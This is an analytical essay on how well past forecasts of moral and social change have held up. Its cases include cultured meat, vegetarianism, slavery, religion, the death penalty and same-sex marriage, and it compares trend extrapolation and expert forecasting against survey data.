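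Most of the resolved predictions were about when cultured meat would go on sale. Dullaghan counted 65 of these, of which 56 were wrong, all because they were too optimistic. The rest of the wrong predictions were about prices, mass production and particular kinds of meat. (These subtotals add up to 88 rather than 84, apparently because he later corrected the number of wrong sales predictions from 52 to 56 without changing the total.)

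The nine successes are weaker than they look. Three only gave a minimum wait. In December 2018, for example, the Israeli company Aleph Farms predicted that its steak would not be on sale for "at least two years", which was true but would also be true if the steak never went on sale. The company had also predicted that month that the steak would be ready to sell within two years, which Dullaghan counted as wrong. A fourth success was Eat Just's announcement that it would sell its nugget that same week. A fifth, from 2014, forecast a "commercially viable" product within seven years, but the nugget sold at a loss, so it hardly fits that description.

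That leaves four substantive predictions. Peter Verstrate of the Dutch company Mosa Meat predicted in 2016 that expensive products would be available in five years. In 2018 Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute predicted high-priced products in two to three years, and a group of unnamed scientists said two years. In January 2020 the biologist Kate Krueger thought nuggets and burgers might arrive within two years. All four count as correct only because of the Singapore nugget. Nobody in the collection who looked more than seven years ahead correctly predicted when sales would begin.

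The count probably exaggerates how bad forecasters were. Dullaghan didn't search systematically, and many of the predictions were too vague to score with confidence. More seriously, a count made in 2021 includes only predictions that were due by then. It leaves out anyone who expected cultured meat in 2035, and people who thought it would never work had little reason to publish a date. Producers also had a reason to be optimistic in public, because they needed investors. This could explain why the errors go in one direction, but it doesn't make the published predictions any more reliable. The next batch, which came due at the end of 2021, did no better and brought Dullaghan's tally for sales to 10 right and 80 wrong.

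### The 2022 panel and its critics

Rethink Priorities then tried to get better forecasts from people who had no product to sell. For *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (2022), Dullaghan and his colleague Linch Zhang paid six people to spend 15 hours each on a set of questions. Five were highly ranked forecasters from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and one was a cultured-meat scientist. None could see the others' answers.

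The main questions were about the quantity sold in any 12-month period, counting only products in which most of the meat came from cultured cells. Companies can sell small amounts at a loss, so Dullaghan and Zhang thought quantity was a better sign of success than price.

| Metric tons sold in a year | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
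| More than 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million | not asked | not asked | 9% |

For scale, the United States produced between 90,000 and 180,000 metric tons of plant-based meat in 2020, and the world produces about 545 million tons of conventional meat and seafood a year. So the panel thought it more likely than not that, even in 2051, cultured meat would sell less than plant-based meat already did in the United States alone. Kearney forecast that cultured meat would have 10% of the market in 2030, which would be more than 30 million tons at ordinary meat prices. The panel gave a 3% chance of cultured meat reaching 1 million tons by the end of 2031.

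The panel disagreed about whether factories could ever grow meat more efficiently than an animal does. One forecaster expected people to be able to copy anything nature can do, while another regarded the animal as an already well-optimized bioreactor. The panel also disagreed about which technologies to compare cultured meat with. Solar panels and genome sequencing became dramatically cheaper, but a pessimist can reply that solar panels succeeded by not copying plants. The forecasters all assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before the date they were forecasting, which is a much larger assumption for 2051 than for 2031.

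In 2025 The Unjournal, a project that commissions public reviews of research, asked a forecaster and a cell biologist to evaluate the panel's work. Both thought it too pessimistic. One of their objections is mathematical. Rethink Priorities converted each probability p into odds, took the geometric mean, and converted the result back:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₆)^(1/6), where o = p / (1 − p)

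This is the same as averaging the log-odds, and it gives more weight to very low probabilities than a simple average does. Two of the six forecasters had given more than a 40% chance to 50 million tons by 2051, but the combined figure was 9%. If two people say 40% and four say 3.7%, for instance, the formula gives 9%, while a simple average gives 16%. Neither is obviously right, but reporting only the 9% hides that the panel had split into two camps.

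The reviewers also criticized the panel's evidence and questions. A reference sheet listed the cost of one ingredient at 1,000 times the correct figure, although it's unclear how many forecasters used it. The cost studies described what meat would cost under certain conditions, but the forecasters may have read them as predictions. The questions were about mass-market meat, but a new industry might more naturally begin with foie gras or salmon for people who can afford it.

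Their other argument was that the field had progressed since 2022. By the biologist's count, eight companies or products had approval, total funding had passed $3 billion, and companies were claiming production costs below $20 a kilogram. Zhang had said in 2022 that prices below $100 a kilogram would change his mind, so if the companies' claims are right, that condition has been met. Dullaghan had asked for a public demonstration of production in batches of more than 1,000 tons within two years, which would have been harder to fake, but no such demonstration took place.

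Dullaghan's test is closer to what the panel was forecasting, because an industry can have plenty of approvals, researchers and funding without selling much meat. The forecaster who reviewed the panel's work agreed that sales would probably not reach 100,000 tons by 2031. He disagreed mainly about 2051, for which he thought the panel's 46% was far too low. So the two sides hardly differ on questions that will resolve soon. He also thought the panel's forecast had reduced philanthropic funding, in which case the forecast may have helped make itself come true.

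### Cultured meat in 2026

Most of the news since then supports the pessimists. In November 2026, The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) reported that investment had dried up because of high costs, slow regulation, consumer skepticism and the difficulty of scaling up. In 2018, Aleph Farms expected to be ready within two years. *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the company won approval in Singapore only in 2026 and now aims to reach restaurants there in 2027.

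Cultured meat has also met political obstacles. *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* (Scott-Reid, 2025) described a growing number of bans, and ranchers who oppose them. A federal appeals court has since upheld Florida's ban (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). Two producers, Wildtype and Upside Foods, are challenging Texas's two-year ban on sales, which they argue protects the state's cattle industry from competition. The 2022 panel gave only an 18% chance of large protests against cultured meat by 2031 if the industry got going, but it didn't ask about bans, which legislators can pass without protests.

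Friedrich, whose 2018 prediction was one of the four good ones, still expects cultivated meat to succeed. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) recalls sharing a single nugget with a friend in 2016 that he guesses cost $15,000. In March 2025, more than 60 people in Washington ate a five-course dinner built around cultivated meatballs and salmon. That is impressive progress in cost, but a dinner for 60 is little evidence of whether anyone can produce 100,000 tons.

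### Concern for animals

Forecasts about concern for animals have been much more accurate than forecasts about diet. In *Animals' Rights* (1892), Salt quotes the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's prediction that humanity would one day "extend its mantle over everything which breathes". Bentham thought this would improve the lives of animals that work for people or "supply our wants", which doesn't require anyone to stop eating them. In 1811 members of the House of Lords jeered at Lord Erskine for pleading for animals. In 1822 Parliament passed Martin's Act, which protected cattle and beasts of burden from ill-treatment. Salt argued that once the law protected some animals, there was no reason not to keep extending that protection to others.

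He was right about that. The European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens took full effect in 2012, and British law has recognized animals as sentient since 2022. In the United States, 78% of Massachusetts voters in 2016 and 63% of California voters in 2018 voted to ban the sale of eggs and some kinds of meat from animals kept in very small enclosures.

Opinion has moved in the same direction. The share of Americans who told Gallup that animals deserve the same rights as people rose from 25% in 2008 to 32% in 2015. The share who found medical testing on animals morally acceptable fell from 65% in 2001 to 51% in 2017.

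This hardly changed what people ate. Even if every vegetarian and vegan in the country was among the 32% who wanted equal rights for animals in 2015, about three-quarters of that 32% ate meat. Some of them may not have meant their answer literally, and others may have meant it but eaten meat anyway, because agreeing with a pollster, or even voting for larger cages, is much easier than changing a diet.

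Salt has so far been wrong about what people would eat but largely right about the law. Forecasters overestimated the spread of vegetarianism and, by a wider margin, the technology that was supposed to make it unnecessary. This doesn't show that they overestimated how much people would come to care about animals. RethinkX assumed that people would switch to save money, so its forecast has no bearing on that question.

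It is harder to check whether more people have come to think that eating meat is wrong. Gallup's yearly list of moral issues includes wearing fur and testing medicines on animals, but not eating meat. Another test would be how many people choose cultured meat to avoid slaughter, but this has to wait until shops sell it as cheaply as ordinary meat.

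## How did forecasts fare on other moral questions?

Same-sex marriage and vegetarianism are only two cases, so forecasters could have done badly on both and still be good in general. At least three older forecasts have a named author and a known outcome. Oliver Ellsworth expected slavery to fade from the United States, Peter Berger expected religion to shrink to a few small sects, and Justice Potter Stewart thought the American death penalty was finished. All three were badly wrong for decades. This is weaker evidence against forecasting than it seems, because people tend to remember forecasts like these for having failed.

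### Slavery, 1787

On August 22, 1787, the delegates writing the US Constitution debated whether states could go on importing slaves. George Mason of Virginia wanted the federal government to have the power to stop slavery from growing, according to Teaching American History's *Wednesday August 22 Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut saw no need to interfere. "Slavery in time will not be a speck in our Country," he said, in the version printed in *Oliver Ellsworth Speech in the Philadelphia Convention*. He expected population growth to make poor laborers so plentiful that slaves would become useless, and noted that Connecticut had already provided for abolition.

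Ellsworth's words come from James Madison's notes, and it's uncertain when he wrote them. The historian Mary Sarah Bilder thinks Madison wrote up the Convention's last three and a half weeks in 1789, according to the Quill Project's *25 August*. Ellsworth spoke just under four weeks before the end, so his speech is a borderline case. The date hardly matters for scoring the forecast, since nobody knew the outcome in 1789 either.

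The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860. Their share of the population fell from about 18% to 13% only because the free population grew even faster. If the share had kept falling at that pace, slavery would have lasted well into the twenty-first century, but it ended in 1865 after a civil war. Even Connecticut did not abolish slavery completely until 1848.

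Ellsworth correctly predicted that slavery would end but was wrong about how. Poor laborers did become plentiful, but planters did not free their slaves as a result. Like Thoreau and Salt, he gave no date. He also used the forecast to argue for doing nothing, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

He said that anyone who considered slavery "in a moral light" ought to free the slaves already in the country. But he then argued from labor supply, much as RethinkX argued from the price of protein, so he wasn't really forecasting moral opinion.

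### Religion, 1968

Religious belief isn't a moral opinion either, but it shapes many of them, and it has attracted forecasters for about three centuries.

In 1968 Berger, a sociologist, told the *New York Times* that by the twenty-first century religious believers would probably survive only in "small sects, huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture". The forecast rested on the theory that modernization necessarily weakens religion, both in society and in people's minds. Stark quotes the forecast in *Secularization, R.I.P*, an attack on that theory.

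Berger withdrew his forecast before its target date. In *Secularism in retreat*, Berger (1996) called secularization theory essentially mistaken and described the world as "as furiously religious as it ever was". He made exceptions for Western Europe and for an international class of people with Western-style higher education. He argued that modern life had undermined old certainties, and that many people found this so uncomfortable that they joined movements promising new ones. He later said in an interview that changing his mind had taken close to twenty years (Berkley Center, *A Discussion with Peter Berger, Professor Emeritus at Boston University*, 2015).

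His 1968 forecast that only a few small sects would remain was far off. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) estimates that 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, down from 76.7% in 2010. China alone had 1.3 billion of the 1.9 billion people without a religion, so in the rest of the world only about one person in ten had none. People can identify with a religion without believing much of it, so belief may be less common than identification.

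Individuals did move away from religion, as Berger expected. Pew Research Center compared the childhood and current religions of adults aged 18 to 54 in 117 countries and territories. For every person who grew up without a religion and later joined one, 3.2 had left religion altogether. But people without a religion are older on average and have fewer children, which offset most of their gains from switching. A forecast based only on this switching would have got the direction right but greatly overestimated the growth in the share of the world's population without a religion.

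Later data from the United States have weakened the case made by the theory's critics. Around 2000, Stark called the country a "devastating challenge" to the theory, because American religiousness had not declined and the rate of church membership had doubled since the 1830s. But Pew Research Center estimates that the share of Americans without a religion rose from 16.5% in 2010 to 29.7% in 2020. Gallup, which asks only adults, found 2% in 1948 and 24% in 2025. The rise may have paused, since the share of adults was 28% in a 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation*. Berger's forecast was much too sweeping, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from his retraction that only Europe would secularize.

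Stark lists many earlier forecasts of religion's end. The English freethinker Thomas Woolston, writing around 1710, expected Christianity to be gone by 1900, and Voltaire later predicted its end within fifty years. In 1822 Thomas Jefferson predicted that every young man then living in the United States would die a Unitarian, but a generation later Unitarians were as scarce as ever. Auguste Comte and Friedrich Engels also expected religion to end but were careful not to name a year. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace told students in a 1966 textbook that "the evolutionary future of religion is extinction", a line that the encyclopedia entry *Sociology of Religion* also quotes. Wallace allowed several hundred years, so it is too early to judge his forecast, though Stark counts it as a failure.

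### The death penalty, 1972

On June 29, 1972, the US Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 in *Furman v. Georgia* that the death penalty, as the states then applied it, was unconstitutional. Justice Stewart, who had helped form the majority, told his clerks that the US death penalty "was finished", according to The Marshall Project's *It's Been 40 Years Since the Supreme Court Tried to Fix the Death Penalty* (2016).

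The next day, legislators in five states announced bills to bring back the death penalty, as Banner recounts in *The Death Penalty's Strange Career*. By 1976, 35 states had passed new laws, and the Court upheld Georgia's in *Gregg v. Georgia*. Executions resumed in January 1977. There had been 1,429 by March 2016, with a peak of 98 in 1999.

Public opinion moved against Stewart's forecast too. Gallup found 50% for the death penalty and 42% against it in March 1972, 57% and 32% that November, and 65% and 28% in 1976. Support rose by almost 4 points a year, compared with 2.4 points a year for same-sex marriage between 2009 and 2022. Banner thinks growing demand for law and order would have brought the penalty back anyway, and the ruling only sped this up. The polls can't show whether this is true, because the ruling and a presidential campaign both came between the two 1972 polls.

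Well-informed people thought Americans had given up on the death penalty, mostly because the country had almost stopped using it. Executions fell from 197 in 1935 to between 50 and 100 a year in the 1950s, and then to none. Early in 1972, California's supreme court took the decline as proof that capital punishment was "unacceptable to society today" (quoted in Gilliss 1973, *The Furman Case*). The court explicitly declined to rely on opinion polls. That November, California's voters restored the death penalty by 2 to 1.

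The last part of the decline had little to do with what the public wanted. Meltsner (1973), in *Litigating Against the Death Penalty*, describes how he and other lawyers at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund decided in 1966 to try to block every execution in the country. They sent hundreds of lawyers a kit of ready-made papers that even a newcomer could use to get an execution postponed. They reasoned that each year without executions would make it harder to claim that Americans needed them. By May 1968, almost a year had passed without an execution.

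As Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in his *Furman* dissent, executions fell to zero partly because of the lawyers' success, so the fall was unreliable evidence of a change in moral opinion. The lawyers' own expectation was no more accurate. In March 1972, after five years without executions, supporters of the death penalty outnumbered opponents. Gilliss, writing a few months after the ruling, treated whether states could repair their laws as an open question. That was a much better reading than Stewart's, though it wasn't a forecast.

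The death penalty has since declined again. Judges and juries imposed more than 300 death sentences a year in the mid-1990s and 73 in 2015. Catholic Mobilizing Network, which campaigns for abolition, reports in *Forty-nine years after Furman v. Georgia, the country is rendering its own opinion on the death penalty* that death sentences and executions both fell by more than 80% between 2000 and 2021. Even if the penalty eventually disappears, Stewart will have been wrong by half a century, because he said it was already finished.

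Even the size of the error in forecasting opinion depends on which survey question is used. Between 1977 and 1998, 66% to 76% of Americans favored the death penalty for murder. When pollsters in the late 1980s and early 1990s offered life without parole as an alternative, slightly less than half preferred the death penalty. When the alternative also included restitution to the victim's family, about 30% did.

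### Abortion, 1973

People often say that the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade* was expected to settle the abortion question. We can't score that as a forecast without knowing who expected it and whether they meant the law, the protests or the answers people give to pollsters. The decision did not settle the law, since the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. Banner mentions *Roe* alongside *Furman* as a ruling that mobilized its opponents, but opponents can become more active without any change in public opinion.

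### Which forecasts get remembered

The failed forecasts on slavery, religion and the death penalty are not a random sample, so they are weaker evidence against forecasting than they look. Stark was collecting forecasts that would discredit a theory he rejected. Stewart's remark to his clerks is on record because a writer spent years on archives and interviews for a book about a ruling that didn't last. A private remark that came true would have been less interesting, and perhaps nobody would have repeated it.

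Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts turn out to be right. If later writers mention half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will come across ten failures and four successes. They will conclude that about 70% of forecasts fail, when the true figure is 20%.

It is easy to think of dull forecasts that would have been right in the cases above, but histories would not have recorded them. Someone who predicted in 1977 that most Americans would still favor the death penalty in 1998 would have been right. A 2010 forecast that the religious share of the world's population would stay the same would have been off by less than one percentage point in 2020.

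The bias can also favor forecasts that look successful. Salt quoted Bentham's prediction about animals because it suited his cause and seemed to be coming true. Campaigners have good reason to remember predictions that support their cause, so a collection of famous quotations can make forecasters look foolish or far-sighted, depending on who collected it.

A fair test must score every forecast on a list fixed before the outcomes were known. The 1998 Gallup and *USA Today* poll about life in 2025 comes close, since anyone can check both its right and wrong answers. Strimling and colleagues' 63 survey questions serve the same purpose for forecasts of moral opinion.

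An older attempt is *Values and the Future*, which the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher published in 1969. It included Rescher's questionnaire about American values in the year 2000. According to a review in Reason, also titled *Values and the Future*, the book tried to forecast how a wide range of new technologies would affect values by then. The reviewer wondered whether anyone could study values scientifically at all. A questionnaire is a much better design than a collection of quotations, because the people answering couldn't know which of their answers would later look foolish.

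Such a questionnaire is harder to score than to write, because the General Social Survey began too late to provide a baseline from the 1960s. It can also only test forecasts about the values it lists. *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000* (Rescher, 1967) started from a list drawn up by a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Rescher noticed that the list stressed social values and virtues of ability but left out the traditional virtues of character. Nobody could use it to check whether forecasters had foreseen a change in how much Americans valued virtues such as thrift or chastity.

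Fixing the list in advance doesn't make the questions equally hard, either, so a score still needs a no-change forecast beside it.

The famous forecasts offer no such comparison. They can only get separate marks for direction and speed:

| Forecast | Outcome | Direction | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ellsworth, 1787: slavery will fade away | About 700,000 enslaved people in 1790, almost 4 million in 1860, abolition in 1865 | Wrong for over 70 years, then right | No date given |
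| Jefferson, 1822: every young American man will die a Unitarian | Unitarians as scarce a generation later | Wrong | Wrong |
| Berger, 1968: only small sects of believers by the twenty-first century | 76% of the world's people had a religion in 2020 | Right in Western Europe and the United States, unclear worldwide | Wrong |
| Stewart, 1972: the US death penalty is finished | New laws in 35 states by 1976, 98 executions in 1999 | Wrong until about 2000 | Wrong |

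## Does extrapolating the past trend work, and do experts do better?

Trend extrapolation is the simplest way to forecast an opinion that is already changing. The forecaster measures how fast the opinion has changed and assumes it will keep changing at that rate, without needing to know why. Strimling and colleagues found that extrapolation was more accurate than a forecast of no change, on average, across dozens of questions from the General Social Survey. But the projection for any single question can depend heavily on which polls it starts from.

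### Projecting same-sex marriage from 2004 and from 2009

Straight-line extrapolation adds the same number of percentage points each year. Log-odds extrapolation adds the same amount to the log-odds each year and then converts the result back to a share. With two polls, the formula is:

L(target) = L₂ + (L₂ − L₁) × h / b

L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds in the first and second polls, b is the number of years between the polls, and h is the number of years from the second poll to the target date.

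Gallup found 27% support for same-sex marriage in March 1996 and 42% in May 2004. In log-odds, support rose from −0.995 to −0.323, a gain of 0.672 in just over eight years. A forecaster who extrapolated that rate from May 2004 would have added 0.907 over the 11 years to May 2015, giving log-odds of 0.584, or 64% support. Gallup found 60%, so the forecast would have been 4 points too high. For May 2025, the same method gives 80%, 12 points above Gallup's 68%.

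A forecaster who waited until May 2009 would have had five more years of data but made a worse forecast for 2015. Support was 40% that month, slightly lower than in 2004, so the average yearly increase since 1996 had almost halved. Extending that trend gives 47% for 2015, 13 points too low, and 58% for 2025, 10 points too low.

The table adds two other starting points. One uses Gallup's March 2004 poll, in which interviewers did not ask about gay rights immediately before this question. The other fits a line to all the polls in Gallup's main series from 1996 to 2009.

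| Polls used | 2015, straight line | 2015, log-odds | 2025, straight line | 2025, log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1996 and May 2004 | 62% | 64% | 81% | 80% |
| March 1996 and March 2004 | 41% | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| March 1996 and May 2009 | 46% | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| All polls, 1996 to 2009 | 49% | 50% | 59% | 61% |
| Gallup's result | 60% | 60% | 68% | 68% |

It hardly matters here whether the forecaster uses a straight line or log-odds, because none of the projections gets close to 0 or 100%.

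The choice of polls matters far more. Two polls taken two months apart in 2004 lead to forecasts for 2015 that differ by more than 20 points. A careful forecaster would have rejected the March 2004 poll because its lead-in questions didn't match those of the 1996 poll. But someone who took the figures from news reports could easily have used it.

Ordinary polling error also makes these forecasts less accurate. In a straight-line forecast, an error in the second poll grows by a factor of 1 + h/b, where h is the number of years forecast ahead and b is the number of years between the two polls. From 2004 to 2015 that factor is about 2.3, so a four-point error in the poll becomes an error of more than nine points in the forecast. In a log-odds projection, if true support in May 2004 was 38% or 46% instead of 42%, the forecast for 2015 becomes 55% or 72%. A longer base period reduces the factor,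 which is only about 1.5 for the forecast made in 2009. But it doesn't help when the trend changes pace, as it did after 2009.

All of these projections beat a no-change forecast, which would have been 18 points too low for 2015 if made in May 2004 and 20 points too low if made in 2009. This is an easy test to pass, because same-sex marriage is famous for how far opinion moved, and someone forecasting in 2004 didn't know that it would move so far.

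### Which opinions keep moving in one direction?

Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, distinguish three kinds of political issue in the United States:

- On partisan issues, such as taxes and health care, the two parties regularly take opposite sides. Opinion swings against the party of the president.
- On nonpartisan issues, such as the space program, the parties mostly agree or differ only for short periods. Opinion may hold still or wander, but not in step with changes of government.
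- On cultural-shift issues, opinion moves in one direction for decades. Their examples are equal rights for Black Americans, women and gay people.

Political scientists call the swing on partisan issues thermostatic, because people want less of a policy when they think the government is providing too much of it, and more when they think it is providing too little. *Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier working paper by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), shows that this swing can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose policy runs from 0 (most active government) to 100 (least active), and Democrats set it at 30 when in power while Republicans set it at 70. A third of voters want it below 30, a third between 30 and 70, and a third above 70. Under a Democratic president, only the first third want the government to do more, so support for more government polls at 33%. Under a Republican,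 the middle third joins them and support rises to 67%. A forecaster who extended that rise would expect 100% next, but support falls back to 33% when the Democrats return.

To test the idea, Coggins and colleagues combined 364 survey questions, asked 7,693 times in all, into 66 series, each on one policy. They then checked whether opinion moved, on average, away from the position of the president's party. The table shows their results, with trends in percentage points a year toward the liberal side.

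| Kind of issue | Series tested | Movement away from the president's party | Long-term trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan | 21 | In 20 of 21 series, about half of them significantly | −0.15, not significant |
| Nonpartisan | 10 | In 4 of 10 series, none significantly | −0.05, not significant |
| Cultural shift | 3 | None significant | +0.35 (race), +0.44 (women), +0.68 (gay people) |

Only trends on the cultural-shift issues can be extrapolated. On a partisan issue, the best long-range forecast is close to the historical average, and the best short-range forecast is a move away from the president's party. For example, in the abortion series that Coggins and colleagues built, the liberal share stayed between 60% and 70% for decades and moved against the president within that range. Extrapolating from a period when the share was rising would soon have produced a wrong forecast. On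 nonpartisan issues there is no reason to expect a trend or a regular swing, so a no-change forecast is a sensible default.

Only three of the 34 series trended, but most of the series are about what the government should do or spend. Questions about right and wrong may well trend more often. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the pattern, though, because some of the questions about equality also asked whether the government should do more or less, and those series trended.

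It is much harder to tell early which kind of issue something is. Coggins and colleagues classified issues by their own judgment, without a formal rule, and described their results more as illustrations of a pattern than as strict tests. They also classified the equality issues after decades of movement in one direction. A forecaster in 1980 could not have classified gay rights this way, because the series begins in 1978.

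Their theory does suggest two checks that a forecaster could make sooner. A cultural shift should continue when the presidency changes hands, and it should be visible among supporters of both parties. Support for same-sex marriage passed both checks for a long time. It rose under presidents of both parties, and Lotz reports that from 2004 to 2022 it rose 33 points in each party, from 54% to 87% among Democrats and from 22% to 55% among Republicans.

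Since then it has failed the second check, because support has fallen sharply among Republicans but not among Democrats. National support also kept slipping after a Republican took office in January 2025, whereas a thermostatic swing would have made the public more liberal. Opinion on changing one's gender doesn't fit the thermostatic pattern either. Gallup found that 46% of Americans considered it morally acceptable in 2021 and 38% in 2026. Among Republicans the share dropped from 22% to 5%. Democrats' and independents' views had been fairly stable, but both groups also seem to have become less accepting in the latest poll.

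Republicans seem to be moving toward the views of their party's leaders, who have pushed back against diversity programs. None of the three kinds of issue covers this. Atkinson and colleagues expected cultural shifts to outweigh short-term differences between the parties. Four years may be too short to prove them wrong, but the halt since 2022 suggests that a widening gap between the parties is a good reason to stop extrapolating a trend, even one that has lasted twenty years.

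### Social scientists against simple methods

The best test so far of whether experts do better than extrapolating the past trend is a pair of forecasting tournaments held during the Covid-19 pandemic. The tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), gave teams of social scientists about three years of monthly American data on 12 measures. These included support for each party, political polarization, life satisfaction, and bias against Black and Asian Americans. In May 2020, 86 teams submitted forecasts for each of the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, used more recent data to forecast the remaining six months.

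The organizers compared the teams with 802 members of the public, who saw the same data in the first tournament, and with three methods that require no expertise:

- the average of the past data
- a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes drawn at random from the past
- a straight line fitted to the past data

On average, the social scientists forecast no better than the public. They did significantly better on four of the 12 measures (life satisfaction, polarization, and two measures of how strongly people associate careers with men), but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. In the first tournament, they beat all three simple methods on just one measure. In the second, they did so on five, all of them measures of racial or gender bias, but a straight line had about half their error on polarization. Even against the five best teams for each measure,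 a straight line did better about half the time.

The organizers also scored each forecast by dividing its average error by the error a no-change forecast would have made from one month to the next in the past data. A score above 1 means the forecast did worse than that benchmark, and the scientists' average was above 1 on nine measures in the first tournament and eight in the second. This was a harsh standard, since the scientists had to forecast up to a year ahead during a pandemic, while the benchmark was based on one-month forecasts in calmer times.

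About half the teams relied on theory or intuition instead of a statistical model of the data. In the first tournament, those teams were no more accurate than the public, while teams that used the data were more accurate. Simple statistical models also did better than complicated ones. Teams tended to do better if a member had published research on the topic or had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament. A team's confidence in its forecast was unrelated to its accuracy.

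These advantages were small. Setting aside how hard each measure was to forecast, everything the organizers measured about the teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the differences in accuracy. Teams that revised their May forecasts in November improved because they had newer data, but they did no better than teams that joined in November. Teams that did well in the first tournament tended to do fairly well in the second, but almost none of the first tournament's winners won again.

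The forecasts for the first six months of the pandemic were worse than those for the following six, although one would expect errors to grow the further ahead a forecast reaches. Many measures jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back toward their earlier levels. Teams whose forecasts stayed close to the last pre-pandemic figures missed the jump but did better once it faded.

The tournaments did not test long-range forecasts of moral opinion. Their closest measures were of racial and gender bias, and these came from volunteers on a website, not from a representative sample. Most moral opinions hardly move in 12 months, so experts have little chance to show insight. The tournaments are good evidence against trusting an expert's intuition over a simple projection for next year, but it is still unknown whether a sociologist could beat a trend line over twenty years. Silver's forecasts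 are at least consistent with the results, since he had three variables, many past votes and previous experience of forecasting.

### What people remember about past change

Anyone who forecasts without data relies on a sense of how opinion has been moving, and it's disputed how good that sense is. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana asked 943 Americans about 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control, immigration and gender. Each person estimated how the public had answered 20 of the questions in the earliest and latest surveys available. Mastroianni describes the results in *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, a post on the blog Experimental History.

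People's average estimate of the change was significantly wrong on 49 of the 51 questions. They overestimated the change on 57%, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had grown since the 1980s, when it had fallen. They correctly thought that more Americans would now vote for a woman for president, but greatly overestimated the increase.

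Mastroianni had expected different mistakes. Older people, who had lived through more of the change, were no more accurate than younger people. People overestimated how much belief in climate change had spread, whether or not they believed in it themselves. Mastroianni thinks people rely on a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. A second study supported this explanation. People exaggerated change most on the questions they saw as most closely tied to being liberal or conservative.

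People may also infer opinion from law. Mastroianni cites research by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, who surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in 2015. Respondents' own support didn't change after the ruling, but they thought other people's had risen. A forecaster who made the same inference would have overestimated how fast opinion was changing just after the ruling.

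Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalyzed Mastroianni and Dana's data along with two studies of their own, with 2,236 participants in total. They think people have a good idea of which opinions have changed, in which direction, and whether by a lot or a little, even if they can't give exact figures. Across questions, the correlation between the average perceived change and the actual change was 0.71 or 0.72 in all three studies. Among participants who thought an opinion had changed, 70% got the direction right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In each study, more than 90% of participants tended to give higher estimates for opinions that had actually risen more.

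The two findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. Someone who thought every change was three times its actual size would be wrong about every question but still have a perfect correlation. A correlation of 0.71 also leaves about half of the variation between questions unexplained. So memory is a reasonable guide to which opinions are moving, but a poor one to how fast. Extrapolating a trend requires knowing its speed, which a forecaster should take from polls.

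Vartanova and colleagues also found that people underestimated the fastest changes, including the rise in support for same-sex marriage. They did so even though the changes had already happened and the polls were public, which makes it less surprising that so many people failed to foresee the shift on same-sex marriage. On guns and climate change, people may have inferred public opinion from what they thought mass shootings and a warming planet should have taught the public, though Vartanova and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis to test. Forecasting this way would be dangerous because it substitutes an argument about what people should think for evidence of their actual views.

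They do not claim that people who perceive past change well can also predict future change, and they cite the Forecasting Collaborative's results as a reason for doubt.

### Expecting others to come around

Forecasters' own opinions may also affect their predictions. *Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers et al., 2017) found that people expect others to come to share their views. In the study, 254 Americans gave their opinions on nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and then predicted how public opinion would change. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% predicted that this view would become more common over the next 20 years, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder to get.

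On all nine topics, more than half the participants predicted a future that suited them. For same-sex marriage the figure was 85%, but that alone doesn't prove bias. If most participants supported same-sex marriage, they could have made that prediction just by knowing that support was growing. The comparison between the two sides on abortion is stronger evidence of bias, because both were forecasting the same future and at least one of them had to be wrong.

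In the next experiment, 602 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, estimated how many of the site's workers supported Donald Trump and how many would in a year. Trump's supporters estimated 49% now and 57% in a year, while his opponents estimated 37% and 29%. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 12 points for the present to 28 points for the future. About 35% of the participants actually supported him. When money was at stake, including a $1 bonus for an accurate forecast, Trump's supporters still predicted more growth in his support than his opponents did.

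These biases largely cancel out in a mixed group. The estimates of all 602 people average about 41% support now and 39% in a year, which is nearly a no-change forecast. A group of only supporters would have predicted an eight-point rise. Such bias is a serious problem for forecasts of moral opinion, because the people who publish them are often campaigners, as Salt was.

Rogers et al. also found that the effect is stronger when people see their view as a matter of fact rather than taste. Someone who regards a moral view as fact may expect everyone else to discover it eventually. The effect also appeared outside the United States, in a study of China, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

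People don't always forecast the outcome they want, however. Many of the Americans who expected legal same-sex marriage in the 1998 poll opposed it, while Rauch, who campaigned for it, expected it to take much longer.

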